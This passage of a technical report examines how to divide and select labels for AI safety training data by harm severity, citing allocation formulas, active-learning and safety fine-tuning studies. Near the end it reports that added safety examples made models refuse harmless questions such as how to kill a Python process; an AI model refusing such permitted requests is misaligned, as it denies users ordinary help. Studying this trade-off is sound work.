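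They judge the result by class coverage, which they calculate by grouping all the true matches in the collection into 32 clusters and taking the share of clusters from which the search has found at least one image. In the running pool, the corresponding figure is the share of the 20 severe subtypes with at least one label, which is 4.5/20 = 0.23 for a random sample of 500. A count of severe labels would not distinguish 20 subtypes from 20 variants of one attack. However, class coverage requires labels for every member of the class, so a developer can calculate it on a finished dataset but not on a new pool.

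On an uneven version of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, coverage after 250 labels was 0.95 with their rule, 0.90 when choosing the most uncertain images and 0.88 when choosing the most probable. On photographs of plant species, where half of the classes make up no more than 0.01% of the collection, coverage was 0.68 with both their rule and the uncertainty rule, and 0.63 when choosing the most probable images. Adding a distance-based diversity step to the uncertainty rule helped with one embedding and hurt with another.

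Each of these searches was for one kind of item, but the severe level can include poisonings, attacks on power grids and much else. A search that starts from one example will mostly find similar ones. A separate 250-label search for each of the 20 severe subtypes would take 5,000 labels, ten times the budget. The developer would also need an example of each subtype first, so this approach suits known harms better than unexpected ones.

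### Do severe items lie apart in the embedding?

A proxy needs a boundary in the embedding space that puts most of the severe items on one side, while k-center and DPPs need severe items to be far from everything else. An embedding can have such a boundary even when severe items lie close to other items. Suppose the embeddings of two requests on the same topic differ by 0.1 along a single direction that reflects severity. Their cosine similarity is 0.995, and unrelated topics are 1.41 apart, so a diversity rule treats the two requests as near-copies. A linear classifier that has learned this direction can still tell them apart easily.

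In Zaher and colleagues' experiments on the uneven CIFAR-100, k-center reached a class coverage of 0.087 after 25 rounds, slightly below the 0.111 of random selection. Picking the most uncertain images reached 0.899 with the same embedding. The rare classes were easy to find once a classifier had a few labels, but they weren't isolated enough for k-center to single them out.

The evidence on what embeddings separate is thin, and it gets thinner from topic to severity:

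- **Topic.** The image searches suggest that general-purpose embeddings separate broad categories well and subtle ones less well, since coverage was much lower for plant species than for everyday objects. These were images, and harm topics in text may behave differently.
- **Harmfulness.** The moderation model of Markov and colleagues computes one hidden state for each text and passes it to eight small networks, one per category. On user traffic, it scored 0.84 out of 1 for hateful content and 0.64 for violence, where a random ranking would score about the category's share of the data. Its hidden states therefore contain a good deal of information about harmfulness, at least after training on roughly 220,000 examples.
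- **Severity.** The same model scored 0.85 for hateful threats and 0.44 for extremely graphic violence, so it could detect some of the most severe subcategories. But these scores don't show whether the subcategories lie apart from milder content on the same topic.

None of these studies tested whether severe and moderate items on the same topic are separated in an embedding. The central assumption behind using k-center or a DPP to find severe harms is therefore unproven, and developers should treat any benefit as luck until a test shows otherwise.

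PKU-SafeRLHF would allow such a test, because it has labels for both topic and severity. A researcher could take each severe cybercrime item, find its ten nearest neighbours among the cybercrime items and count how many are severe. If the share is no higher than among cybercrime items in general, distance does not help predict severity within that topic. Training a linear classifier on the same items would show whether a proxy could still separate the severe items from the rest. The result might look too good, though, because models wrote most of the prompts to match a given severity level, so the levels may differ in style as well as in harm.

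A developer can also test cases like version two directly. For the moderation model, Markov and colleagues wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled the gap with either a group of people, which made the sentence hateful, or an object such as a blanket, which made it harmless. Adding 69,000 such constructed examples raised the score for hateful content from 0.42 to 0.55 when the model had no labelled user traffic. A similar template could keep the login request fixed and change only the owner of the account. If neither the proxy score nor the embedding changes much when the owner becomes a power grid operator, the pool's own version of that request will probably go unnoticed, and the developer can have people label some of the constructed pairs instead.

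## How many labels should severe and moderate harms each get?

The best way to divide a labelling budget between severity levels depends on which mistakes the developer most wants to avoid. A developer who wants as few incidents as possible counts every mistake equally, so minor harms matter most because they are the most common. A developer who wants the lowest average harm weights each mistake by its severity, which shifts labels towards moderate and severe items. A developer may also want to protect the worst-served level, even if average harm rises. In the running example's pool, with a budget of 500 labels, the severe level gets between 34 and 100 labels depending on the aim, and 100 labels cover all of its items.

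### Neyman's allocation measures harm but doesn't reduce it

Statisticians have a standard answer to a similar question. In 1934 Jerzy Neyman worked out how to divide a survey sample between strata so that the estimate of an overall average is as precise as possible. A common extension includes costs. If stratum i has N_i items, its outcomes have a standard deviation of S_i, and each label costs c_i, the number of labels should be proportional to

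N_i S_i / √c_i.

The variance of the estimated total is roughly the sum of N_i² S_i² / n_i, where n_i is the number of labels in stratum i. One more label in stratum i lowers the variance by about N_i² S_i² / n_i². A dollar buys 1/c_i labels, so an extra dollar lowers the variance by about N_i² S_i² / (c_i n_i²). When the budget is divided in the best way, this amount is the same in every stratum, since otherwise moving money between strata would lower the variance further. Solving for n_i gives the formula.

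Suppose a model answers 2% of the minor prompts in the running pool unsafely, 10% of the moderate ones and 30% of the severe ones, and the developer wants to estimate the overall share of unsafe answers. If all labels cost the same, Neyman's formula gives about 258 minor, 230 moderate and 12 severe labels. If severe labels cost 25 times as much as the others, the ratio of severe labels to other labels would be a fifth as large.

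This can badly mislead a developer who needs training data. If the model answered every severe prompt unsafely, the outcomes at that level wouldn't vary, so S would be zero and the formula would give the level no labels. One label would be enough for the estimate, but the model would need many more to learn how to answer these prompts.

Estimation and training are still related, because training a model means minimising an estimate of its loss. In *Representation Matters*, Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) prove that a Neyman-type allocation gives the most precise estimate of a weighted loss for a fixed model. But training changes the model, and therefore the spread of its losses, so to choose training data they instead model how each group's error falls as it gets more labels.

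### A formula for dividing training data

In Rolf and colleagues' model, the error on group i is approximately

σ_i² / n_i^p + τ_i² / n^q + δ_i.

The first term, whose error constant is σ_i², falls as the group gets more labels of its own. The second falls as the total number of labels n grows, since a model can learn about one group from another group's labels. The third is the error that remains however many labels there are.

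The average error weights each group by its prevalence γ_i, the group's share of the population. With a fixed total, only the first term depends on how the developer divides the labels, so the quantity to minimise is the sum of γ_i σ_i² / n_i^p. One more label in group i lowers this by about p γ_i σ_i² / n_i^(p+1). At the best division that reduction is the same for every group, which makes n_i proportional to

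(γ_i σ_i²)^(1/(p+1)).

With p = 1 and equal error constants, this is the square-root allocation that worked well in the hundred-item example. A smaller p moves the allocation closer to the groups' frequencies, and a larger p moves it closer to equal shares.

Even a developer who counts every mistake equally should give rare groups a larger share of the labels than their share of the population. A proportional sample leaves a small group with few labels, and an extra label reduces error most in a group that has few. Rolf and colleagues prove that, when the error constants are equal, any group of below-average size should get at least its population share of the labels.

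Rolf and colleagues don't consider severity. A simple extension multiplies each group's error by a severity weight w_i. The derivation stays the same, and n_i becomes proportional to

(w_i γ_i σ_i²)^(1/(p+1)).

If some labels cost more than others, the developer also divides the bracket by the label cost c_i. With p = 1, the number of labels is then proportional to 1/√c_i, other things equal, as in Neyman's formula.

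### The formula applied to the running pool

If p = 1 and every error constant is 1, a level with n labels has an error rate of 1/n. With severity weights of 1, 10 and 100, the bracket is 0.7 for minor, 2.9 for moderate and 1 for severe items. The square roots are about 0.84, 1.70 and 1, so the formula gives minor items 118 labels, moderate items 241 and severe items 141.

But only 100 severe items exist. The developer labels all of them and divides the other 400 labels between the minor and moderate levels in the same ratio as before, which gives 132 for minor and 268 for moderate.

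The table compares this division with others. The weighted error is the average harm per item under the model. The last column shows the number of mistakes in 10,000 new items with the same mix as the pool.

| Division | Minor, moderate, severe labels | Weighted error | Largest part from one level | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 350, 145, 5 | 0.222 | 0.200 | 60.0 |
| Fewest mistakes | 284, 182, 34 | 0.048 | 0.029 | 43.5 |
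| Even, until severe items run out | 200, 200, 100 | 0.028 | 0.015 | 50.5 |
| By total harm | 78, 322, 100 | 0.028 | 0.010 | 99.7 |
| Lowest weighted error | 132, 268, 100 | 0.026 | 0.011 | 64.9 |

Proportional sampling leads to 20 mistakes at each level, and the 20 severe ones cause 90% of the harm. Even a developer who ignores severity could do better by giving the severe level 34 labels, which reduces total mistakes from 60 to 43.5. The division with the lowest weighted error leads to slightly more mistakes than proportional sampling because it gives the minor level only 132 labels. A company that has to explain each incident in public might not accept more mistakes in exchange for a lower weighted error.

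To protect the worst-served level, a developer can compare levels by error rate or by weighted harm. To equalize error rates, the developer needs the same number of labels for each level, which comes to 200, 200 and 100 once the severe items run out. The fourth view's sharing rule gives the same split when it has no floors. Equalizing weighted harm instead requires labels in proportion to each level's total harm, as the third view's argument implies.

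The even division uses no severity weights, yet its weighted error is only 7% above the lowest possible. Most of the improvement over proportional sampling comes from the first few dozen severe labels. If the other labels keep their proportions, raising the number of severe labels from 5 to 20 cuts the weighted error from 0.222 to 0.073. Raising it to 40 cuts the error to 0.049, and raising it to 100 cuts it only to 0.037. These figures assume that the proxy finds every severe item without false alarms.

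### Changing the weights, the learning curve and the price

With the other weights unchanged, the formula gives the severe level 55 labels at a severe weight of 10 and 75 at a weight of 20. Above a weight of about 40, the developer labels every severe item, so the exact weight no longer matters. This happens only because severe items are so scarce. In a pool of a million items, the weight would still make a large difference.

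The exponent p has a greater effect on how much the developer gains. Rolf and colleagues derive p = 1 for a simple linear model in which groups differ only by a constant. The exponents they fitted to real datasets ranged from about 0.02 to 0.54, so errors fell much more slowly. The table shows the effect on the running pool, counting only the part of the error that depends on the division.

| Exponent p | Minor, moderate, severe labels | Reduction in weighted error from proportional sampling |
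|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132, 268, 100 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 112, 288, 100 | 54% |
| 0.2 | 94, 306, 100 | 20% |

With p = 0.2, the severe level still gets all its items labelled, but those labels reduce errors much less. Going from five severe labels to 100 lowers the error rate at that level only from 72% to 40%. The recommendation to label severe items is therefore more reliable than any forecast of how much safer the model will be.

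Another assumption is that each label teaches the model about its whole level. Suppose instead that the model has to learn each group of near-copies separately, and that the pool has 700 minor groups, 290 moderate groups and 20 severe subtypes, as in the facility location example. The formula then gives 199, 261 and 40 labels, or two for each severe subtype. It also gives each minor group less than a third of a label, where a power law hardly makes sense, so 40 is only a rough figure. Still, the answer depends on how finely the developer divides the pool.

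Labels for severe harms may also cost more, because they can require specialists. The next table keeps p = 1 and a total budget that would buy 500 ordinary labels.

| Price of a severe label, in ordinary labels | Minor, moderate, severe labels | Share of budget spent on severe labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132, 268, 100 | 20% |
| 4 | 92, 188, 55 | 44% |
| 10 | 73, 149, 28 | 55% |
| 25 | 55, 113, 13 | 66% |

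As the price of severe labels rises, the severe level gets fewer labels but a larger share of the budget. At 25 times the ordinary price, it still gets 13 labels, about three times as many as in a proportional sample that costs the same.

These price ratios are invented, since published prices for expert labels of severe harms seem to be rare. If a specialist charged $100 an hour and spent three minutes on each item, a label would cost $5, or about 60 times what Hakimi and colleagues paid for crowd work. Under the formula, a developer would then buy six severe labels. But 500 crowd-work labels cost so little that a developer with that budget should raise it before deciding how to divide it.

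Because experts often disagree, a developer may also want two opinions on each severe item, which doubles the cost of labeling it. With p = 1, this doubling lowers the ratio of severe labels to other labels by about 30%, as long as the severe items don't run out.

### Can moderate examples teach a model about severe harm?

If a model learns to refuse severe requests from moderate examples, extra severe labels may be worth little. To see how much this matters, suppose that each moderate label teaches the model as much about severe harm as a fraction t of a severe label. With p = 1, the error at the severe level becomes

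1 / (n_severe + t · n_moderate).

The developer should still label all 100 severe items if t is 0.1, meaning ten moderate labels are worth one severe label. The best number of severe labels falls to 92 if t is 0.2, to 60 if it is 0.3 and to 19 if it is 0.4. Above about 0.44, it is zero, because moderate labels then help enough with both levels that labeling a moderate item is always better than labeling a severe one.

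Overestimating t is much worse than underestimating it. If a developer labels all 100 severe items when t is actually 0.5, the weighted error is about 10% higher than it needs to be. But if the developer labels no severe items and t turns out to be zero, the model gets no training on severe harms. A developer who doesn't know t should therefore label at least a few dozen severe items.

In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a lot of transfer between topics. They started with a small language model that gave harmful answers to more than 90% of their test prompts. They fine-tuned copies of it on 1,000 examples each, half ordinary helpful answers and half safe answers to harmful requests. The harmful requests covered a broad range of harms for some copies, and only harassment or only illegal activity for others. A larger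 model produced the training answers by revising harmful drafts according to one of four sets of ethical principles.

All the narrowly trained models became much safer, both in general and on a topic held out of their training data. Even the worst of them gave harmful answers about 56 percentage points less often than the starting model. They were still less safe than the broadly trained models, so adding examples from other topics helped somewhat.

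The most relevant test for severe harms measures whether training on harassment carries over to chemical and biological requests. The researchers checked 700 harassment prompts and removed two that also involved chemical or biological content. But the test set also contains mild requests, such as where to buy party drugs. Good results could come from refusing minor and moderate requests, so they are weak evidence of how the model would treat someone making a chemical weapon.

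Other findings suggest that transfer is limited. *aiXamine* (2026), which tests language models for safety, security and privacy, found that xAI's Grok 3 scored above 90 in two categories of a safety test and below 70 in three others. Across *aiXamine*'s safety tests, the average gap between a model's best and worst category was 16.8 points. These comparisons don't account for how many training examples each category had, so weak categories could reflect missing data, poor transfer or harder questions.

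Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) do report training shares in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*. They took three models whose built-in safety training had been removed and trained them on about 70% of 10,931 pairs of safe and unsafe answers. The training used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to favour the better answer in each pair. They then tested the models on harmful requests from other sources. The table shows some of the results.

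| Category | Share of training prompts | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 27.4% | 7.1% |
| Illegal activity | 26.1% | 21.6% |
| Privacy violation | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| Fraud and deception | 2.5% | 36.2% |
| Malware and cyberattacks | 2.1% | 24.2% |
| Child sexual abuse | 0.9% | 0.0% |

Categories that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts got harmful answers 29.7% of the time, compared with 16.5% for the others. This fits the idea that a topic needs examples of its own. But child sexual abuse had the smallest share and no harmful answers, while illegal activity had more than a quarter of the prompts and did only moderately well. Requests about child abuse may be easier to recognise as harmful than requests for a misleading advertisement. The study didn't vary the shares, so it can't separate the effect of the number of examples from the effect of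 the topic's difficulty.

Kumar and colleagues reduced harmful answers without adding any labels by arranging the pairs from easy to hard and training in three stages. The rate of harmful answers fell from 29.7% to 7.5% in the rare categories and from 16.5% to 4.4% in the common ones. A developer with few severe examples might therefore gain as much from a better training method as from another round of labelling.

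*The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, by Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), offers a possible explanation for partial transfer. For each of 11 harm categories, they calculated the average difference in a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) across 100 pairs of similar harmful and harmless prompts. They then removed the part that the categories had in common, added the remainder to the activations for harmless prompts, and asked the model whether each prompt could cause harm.

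In all three models tested, the remainders for hate and for adult content had the largest effects, making many harmless prompts seem harmful. Those for several other categories had almost no effect. Models therefore seem to have a general signal for harm, which could carry over from one topic to another, and additional signals specific to some topics. However, Park and colleagues didn't train any models, so the idea that the general signal carries over is a hypothesis.

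All of this evidence concerns topics, and transfer from moderate to severe harm within one topic could well be stronger because the requests are more alike. Transfer probably also depends on the task. If a model should refuse both kinds of request, moderate examples already teach the right response, but a classifier that has to tell the two apart still needs severe examples.

Transfer can even be negative, meaning that examples from one group make the model worse on others. Rolf and colleagues trained a model to recognise malignant skin lesions from 16,965 images, of which 7,401 came from a single study with only benign cases. Leaving out that study improved the model's ranking of the other images from 0.890 to 0.905, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The mildest responses in BingoGuard's early training data also worsened its results on some benchmarks.

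### Minimum shares and reweighting

Rolf and colleagues also tested directly how much the division of training data between groups matters. For each of five datasets, they kept the training set the same size and varied one group's share from 0% to 100%. The most controlled test used photographs of birds, horses, cars and planes. The two groups were animals and vehicles, and the model had to predict whether the subject moves by air or land.

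The average error rose sharply when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training photographs. In the skin images, it rose when fewer than 20% came from patients aged 55 or over. The division between groups affected the error less in the other three datasets, on book reviews, online courses and incomes, but the best division still included some of each group.

Between these extremes, the average error hardly changed, but the errors of the separate groups sometimes changed a lot. This supports using floors, because a developer who avoids very small shares can choose a division that protects the severe level with little effect on the average error. But the thresholds of 10% and 20% don't carry over to a severe level, since the groups in these experiments had thousands of items each and were much more common than most severe harms.

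A developer who already has a proportional sample might prefer to reweight the training loss instead of paying to label additional severe items. If each of the five severe items counts 100 times as much as a minor one, and each moderate item 10 times, the severe items make up 22% of the total weight. However, five items can cover at most five of the 20 severe subtypes, and one wrong label among them would affect more than 4% of the total weight.

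Statisticians measure this loss of information with an effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is the weight of each labelled item. The proportional sample of 500 is equivalent to only about 82 equally weighted labels. A sample of 132 minor, 268 moderate and 100 severe labels, reweighted to represent the same total harm, has an effective size of about 469.

The experiments support this reasoning. Rolf and colleagues tried reweighting groups to match the population, and training the model to reduce the loss of whichever group is doing worst. Both methods helped most when one group had very few examples, but they helped less than dividing the training set well. The second method was better at reducing each group's errors on the image datasets. Simple reweighting had little effect on two of the other datasets and made the book-review model worse. Reweighting is worth trying when there are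 no severe items left to label, but it is a poor substitute for labelling more of them.

### Why a small pilot can mislead

The formula requires an error constant for each severity level and an exponent, which a developer might try to estimate from a first round of labels. Rolf and colleagues tried this with book reviews from two genres. They drew 2,500 reviews from each, fitted their error model and calculated the split that should minimise the larger of the two genres' errors. They repeated this with ten different pilot samples.

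On average, this reduced the worse genre's error compared with equal or proportional shares, but the recommended divisions were very unstable. The recommended share of one genre ranged from 0.02% to 4% for a new training set of 5,000 reviews, and from 0.002% to 82% for 40,000 reviews. The fitted exponents also differed between genres, although the formula assumes they are the same.

A safety pilot would have far less data on severe harms, too little to fit a learning curve. A random sample of 100 labels from the running pool includes one severe item on average, and more than a third of such samples include none.

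*On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* (Cai and Rafi, 2022) shows that Neyman's allocation can also give less precise estimates than equal-sized groups when outcomes vary about equally within each group or when a few outcomes are extreme. Weighted harm is likely to have extreme outcomes, since one severe mistake counts as much as 100 minor ones.

*When and How to Pilot* (Yamin, 2026) simulates experiments based on four field studies. With a pilot of 30 people, Neyman's allocation increased the variance by an average of 72% over the best possible division in a design with strata, whereas balanced assignment increased it by at most 5.59%. The average increase under Neyman's allocation was infinite in six of the nine designs, because a group whose few pilot outcomes happen to be identical appears to have no variation and gets no further observations. The same could happen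 to a severe level if all three severe items in a safety pilot were unsafe.

Yamin proposes a more cautious rule, which calculates a confidence interval for each group's standard deviation and applies Neyman's formula to the midpoints. With a small pilot, the intervals are wide and the division stays almost balanced, moving away from balance only as the evidence improves. In the simulations, the rule's average loss was never more than 0.09 percentage points above that of balanced assignment.

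This rule is for estimation, but a developer can divide training labels similarly, by starting with equal error constants and changing them only on strong evidence. A wrong constant has a limited effect in the running pool. With p = 1, the formula gives the severe level 82 labels if its true error constant is a quarter of the others', and all 100 if it is four times the others'.

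## Do strata and diversity improve trained models?

No published experiment seems to have trained models on safety data selected by both severity level and a diversity rule, so the evidence is indirect. Experiments with other strata, such as harm topics or image classes, mostly found small improvements, which were often larger when the researchers used few examples. None of these experiments reports results by severity, so they can't show whether including a minimum amount of severe-harm data makes a model handle those harms more safely.

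### Balancing harm topics

Fine-tuning a language model on harmless data can weaken its earlier safety training. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *How to Fine-Tune Safely on a Budget*, tested which safety examples best prevent this. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, an open model that Meta released in 2023, on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus 50 to 1,000 safety examples. The examples came from an existing set of 2,483 prompts with safe responses, which a language model had sorted by harm topic. Three of their selection methods were:

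- random: any examples from the set
- balanced: the same number from each topic, picked at random
- central: from each topic, the examples closest to that topic's average embedding.

They then gave each fine-tuned model 700 harmful prompts on 14 topics, and a scoring model rated the answers from 0 (no harm) to 4 (severe harm). On a second benchmark, they measured how often the model answered unsafely when a prompt included an attack on its safety training. With no safety examples, the average harm score was 2.37 and about 58% of attacks succeeded.

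| Safety examples | Harm, random | Harm, balanced | Harm, central | Attack success, random | Attack success, balanced | Attack success, central |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 ± 0.06 | 2.13 ± 0.05 | 2.06 | 50.7% ± 2.5 | 49.5% ± 1.8 | 48.1% |
| 100 | 1.84 ± 0.09 | 1.82 ± 0.20 | 1.52 | 38.7% ± 3.3 | 37.1% ± 4.5 | 28.6% |
| 150 | 1.48 ± 0.11 | 1.32 ± 0.06 | 1.23 | 27.4% ± 3.7 | 23.4% ± 1.1 | 23.9% |
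| 250 | 0.95 ± 0.09 | 0.88 ± 0.07 | 0.95 | 14.4% ± 2.1 | 13.3% ± 1.9 | 14.6% |
| 350 | 0.75 ± 0.06 | 0.73 ± 0.04 | 0.81 | 10.5% ± 1.4 | 10.7% ± 0.8 | 11.8% |
| 500 | 0.64 ± 0.04 | 0.64 ± 0.04 | 0.71 | 8.7% ± 0.9 | 8.4% ± 0.6 | 9.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.57 ± 0.03 | 0.53 ± 0.02 | 0.60 | 7.1% ± 0.9 | 6.4% ± 0.6 | 8.7% |

The ± figures are confidence intervals over repeated runs (ten for random sampling). Central selection always picks the same examples, so it has no interval.

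Balancing the topics made the clearest difference with 150 examples, and even there the intervals overlap slightly. If they are 95% intervals, the difference at 150 is probably more than chance, but it is the largest of seven differences, so it may be partly luck. With 500 examples the harm scores are equal. A random 500 is a fifth of the whole set, so it probably includes enough examples of most topics. A severe level that makes up 1% of a pool would still have only about five items in a random 500, so guaranteeing that level more labels could stay useful at larger budgets than balancing topics does.

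Central examples did much better than random ones at 100 examples, about the same at 250 and worse from 350 onwards. This matches Hacohen and colleagues' finding that typical images are best when labels are very scarce. But the results for central examples are less certain because they come from single runs, which can evidently be misleading. Another method in the study that always picks the same examples had a harm score of 1.39 with 100 examples and 1.44 with 150, although random sampling improved by 0.36 over the same range.

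The type of response also mattered. Pham and colleagues kept the topics balanced but used only examples in which the response refuses a harmful request. This lowered the harm score from 1.82 to 1.59 with 100 examples and from 1.32 to 1.19 with 150. With 100 examples, balancing the topics had lowered the score by only 0.02 compared with random sampling. A fair comparison of selection rules therefore has to keep the type of response the same.

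The harm score rates severity from 0 to 4, but its average is a poor measure of severe harm. An average of 1.32 could mean that about a third of the answers score 4 and the rest score 0, or that most answers score 1 or 2. If balancing the topics mainly prevented mildly harmful answers, the average would fall while the worst answers remained.

Adding more safety examples also made the models refuse more harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). A developer who labels many more severe items should check for the same effect.

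### Balancing classes within k-center selection

*Class-Balanced Active Learning for Image Classification* (Zolfaghari Bengar, van de Weijer and colleagues, 2021) tested k-center selection with and without balanced strata. This is close to the comparison a safety team needs, although the data were photographs and the strata were classes. The experiments used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 70% or 90% of the unlabelled images removed from half of the classes to make them rare. Each run started with 5,000 labelled images, split equally among the classes, and added 2,500 labels in each of four rounds.

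The class of an unlabelled image is unknown, so they estimated it with the current classifier's probabilities. At each step, their greedy method adds the image i with the highest value of

d(i) − λ · Σ over classes c of | needed_c − expected_c |,

where d(i) is the distance to the nearest labelled image and needed_c is the number of labels that class c should get in this round. The term expected_c is the sum of the probabilities for class c over all images in the batch, including i. The parameter λ sets how much balance counts.

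Applied to severity levels instead of classes, this would work as a flexible quota, counting a request with a 30% chance of being severe as 0.3 of a severe label.

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the balancing term added to k-center, averaged over the four rounds.

| Images left in the reduced classes | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (classes equal) | 0.1 | 0.8 |
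| 30% | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Balancing helped in every round at every level of imbalance, but never by more than 1.7 points. On CIFAR-100 it helped almost as much when the classes were equal in size as when they were imbalanced, so part of the benefit seems to come from correcting k-center's tendency to select more from some classes. These results are averages over three runs.

Zolfaghari Bengar and colleagues found that plain k-center's selections followed the class frequencies in the pool, much as random sampling does, and didn't favour the rare classes. This is evidence against relying on k-center alone to find rare harms. K-center probably behaved this way because photographs in a common class differ a lot from one another, so one labelled example can't cover the class. Ordinary user prompts probably vary a lot too.

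The conditions were easier than in safety labelling. In the most uneven version of CIFAR-10, each rare class still made up about 2% of the pool, and the classifier had already been trained on 500 labelled images of it. Dividing each round equally would take 250 labels per class, so the rare classes would run out after about two rounds.

The test set contained equal numbers of each class, but the results give only overall accuracy. If all of the 0.7-point improvement came from the rare half of the classes, accuracy on those classes rose by 1.4 points. Accuracy could also have risen more on the rare classes and fallen on the common ones. In Rolf and colleagues' experiments, the error of a single group sometimes changed a lot while the average hardly moved.

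### Strata by difficulty

Balanced strata can also make a model much worse. In *Coverage-centric Coreset Selection for High Pruning Rates*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2022) sorted training images by how difficult they were for a model. One of their measures was the number of times a model, during training, got an image right and later got it wrong. Their method has three steps:

1. Remove a share of the hardest images.
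2. Divide the range of remaining scores into 50 equal intervals, and treat the images in each interval as a stratum.
3. Share out the budget with the same equal-share rule as Li and colleagues' sampler for reward models, which takes small strata whole, but pick at random within the larger ones.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, when a new network trains on only part of the data. All training was repeated with five random seeds.

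| Selection | 50% of images | 20% of images | 10% of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 93.4 | 88.0 | 79.0 |
| Hardest images | 95.3 | 62.7 | 34.0 |
| Strata only | 95.1 | 81.8 | 59.4 |
| Removal of hard images only | 88.5 | 81.0 | 80.6 |
| Strata and removal | 95.0 | 90.9 | 85.7 |

With 10% of the images, sampling by strata alone scored 20 points lower than random sampling. Sampling by strata and also removing hard images scored almost 7 points higher than random sampling. Zheng and colleagues recommend removing the hardest images when the budget is small because many of them have wrong labels, and because easier images tend to lie in dense parts of the data, where each one represents more of the test set.

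They also tried sampling images with probabilities based on their difficulty scores, which did worse than random sampling at small budgets. Turning severity weights directly into selection probabilities could cause the same problem, though difficulty and severity may behave differently.

The result isn't strong evidence against a small floor for severe examples. Giving 50 difficulty strata equal shares sends a large part of the budget to unusual images, whereas a floor of 20 in the running pool moves only about 15 of 500 labels. Dividing the budget evenly among three severity levels is a larger change and could reduce performance on ordinary requests more than the floor would.

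Removing the hardest items is more dangerous. When only 10% of the images were kept, the best cutoff removed the hardest 30% of the data for CIFAR-10 and the hardest half for CIFAR-100. If severe requests are hard for a model because they are rare or unusual, the same step could remove them all. In the running pool, even a 1% cutoff removes 100 items, as many as the severe level contains.

Choosing the cutoff by overall accuracy would not reliably prevent this. If the test data have the same mix as the running pool, failing on every severe item lowers accuracy by only one point, and a small improvement on minor items could offset that. A developer who wants to remove hard items should exempt those with a high proxy severity, or have a person check them first.

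Zheng and colleagues also measured coverage, using the average distance from a test image to the nearest chosen image. Choosing 10% of the images at random gave an average distance of 0.589, while choosing the hardest 10% gave 0.631. Larger distances generally went with lower accuracy. This supports using measures that average over the pool, such as facility location, rather than k-center's worst-case radius, at least for accuracy on ordinary data. However, average distance, like average accuracy, can miss a lack of coverage in 1% of the pool.

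As it stands, the method can't reduce the human labelling needed, because the difficulty scores come from a model already trained on the whole labelled dataset.

### Choosing safety comparisons by geometry

*Stratified Selective Sampling for Instruction Tuning with Dedicated Scoring Strategy* (Mirza, Weber and Küch, 2025) combines strata with diversity for ordinary instruction data. The method sorts examples by type of task, scores their quality and difficulty, and uses embeddings and clustering to keep the selection varied. A safety team could use severity levels instead of task types as the strata, but the method wasn't designed for safety data.

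In *DOG-DPO*, Zhang, Nian and colleagues (2026) compared it with other ways to choose safety data. Their pool had about 259,000 pairs of responses from five public datasets in which people or models had already marked the better response. They chose 10,000 or 30,000 pairs, trained two small language models on them with DPO, and attacked the models with four sets of harmful prompts.

Their own method applies the log-determinant from D-optimal design. It represents each pair by the difference between the embeddings of its two responses, then converts that difference into a list of features. The greedy rule adds the pair with the best combined score, which gives 90% of the weight to the increase in the log-determinant and 10% to the length of the feature vector. A second version ranks pairs by feature scores alone, with no diversity term.

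The table shows the average percentage of attacks that failed. The models are Google's Gemma 3 1B and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B.

| Selection | Gemma, 10,000 | Gemma, 30,000 | Llama, 10,000 | Llama, 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.9 | 69.2 | 81.0 | 81.1 |
| k-means clusters | 71.3 | 74.9 | 90.7 | 89.8 |
| Mirza and colleagues | 73.2 | 76.5 | 89.7 | 86.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues, no diversity term | 72.7 | 76.9 | 90.8 | 96.1 |
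| Zhang and colleagues, with diversity term | 76.5 | 77.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 |
| All 259,000 pairs | 74.4 | 74.4 | 97.7 | 97.7 |

The version with the diversity term did best among the selections of each size. It beat the version without the term by 4 to 5 points with 10,000 pairs and by less than 1 point with 30,000. The two versions also rank pairs differently, so diversity may not explain the whole gap.

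In a separate test with 30,000 pairs, Zhang and colleagues kept the same rule but selected by feature length alone. The success rate rose from 10.5% to 25.5% for one type of attack and from 2.9% to 21.4% for another. As with GIST and Data-DPO, a quality score worked better with a diversity term than without one.

Some of the results are erratic. Tripling the number of randomly selected pairs hardly changed Llama's score, but training on all the pairs raised it by more than 16 points. Mirza and colleagues' method did worse on Llama with 30,000 pairs than with 10,000, but it improved on Gemma. Zhang and colleagues list only one random seed, so differences of a few points may not recur with other seeds.

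They also checked whether the models had become safer simply by refusing more often. Llama refused 15.7% of 250 harmless prompts after training on their selection, 16.0% after training on a random selection and 12.8% before any training. The standard error of each rate is about 2.3 points, so the test can rule out a large increase in refusals but not a small one.

Zhang and colleagues don't report how many severe pairs each method chose or how the models performed on severe prompts. PKU-SafeRLHF supplied 73,870 of the pairs, so researchers could use its severity labels to count the severe pairs each method chose from that dataset, without training another model.

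Zhang and colleagues reduce some feature values for pairs that are unusual for the dataset they come from, because such pairs may be noise. A severe pair unlike the others would then be less likely to be selected. Like the removal of hard images, this step could discard severe items along with bad data.

### Labelling near-copies on purpose

Google Research (2025) announced a method for labelling unsafe advertisements that deliberately looks for near-copies. According to a summary with the same title as Google's post, *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (2025), a model labels the ads and an algorithm clusters them. Experts then label pairs of similar ads that the model labelled differently, and the model trains on the experts' labels before the next round.

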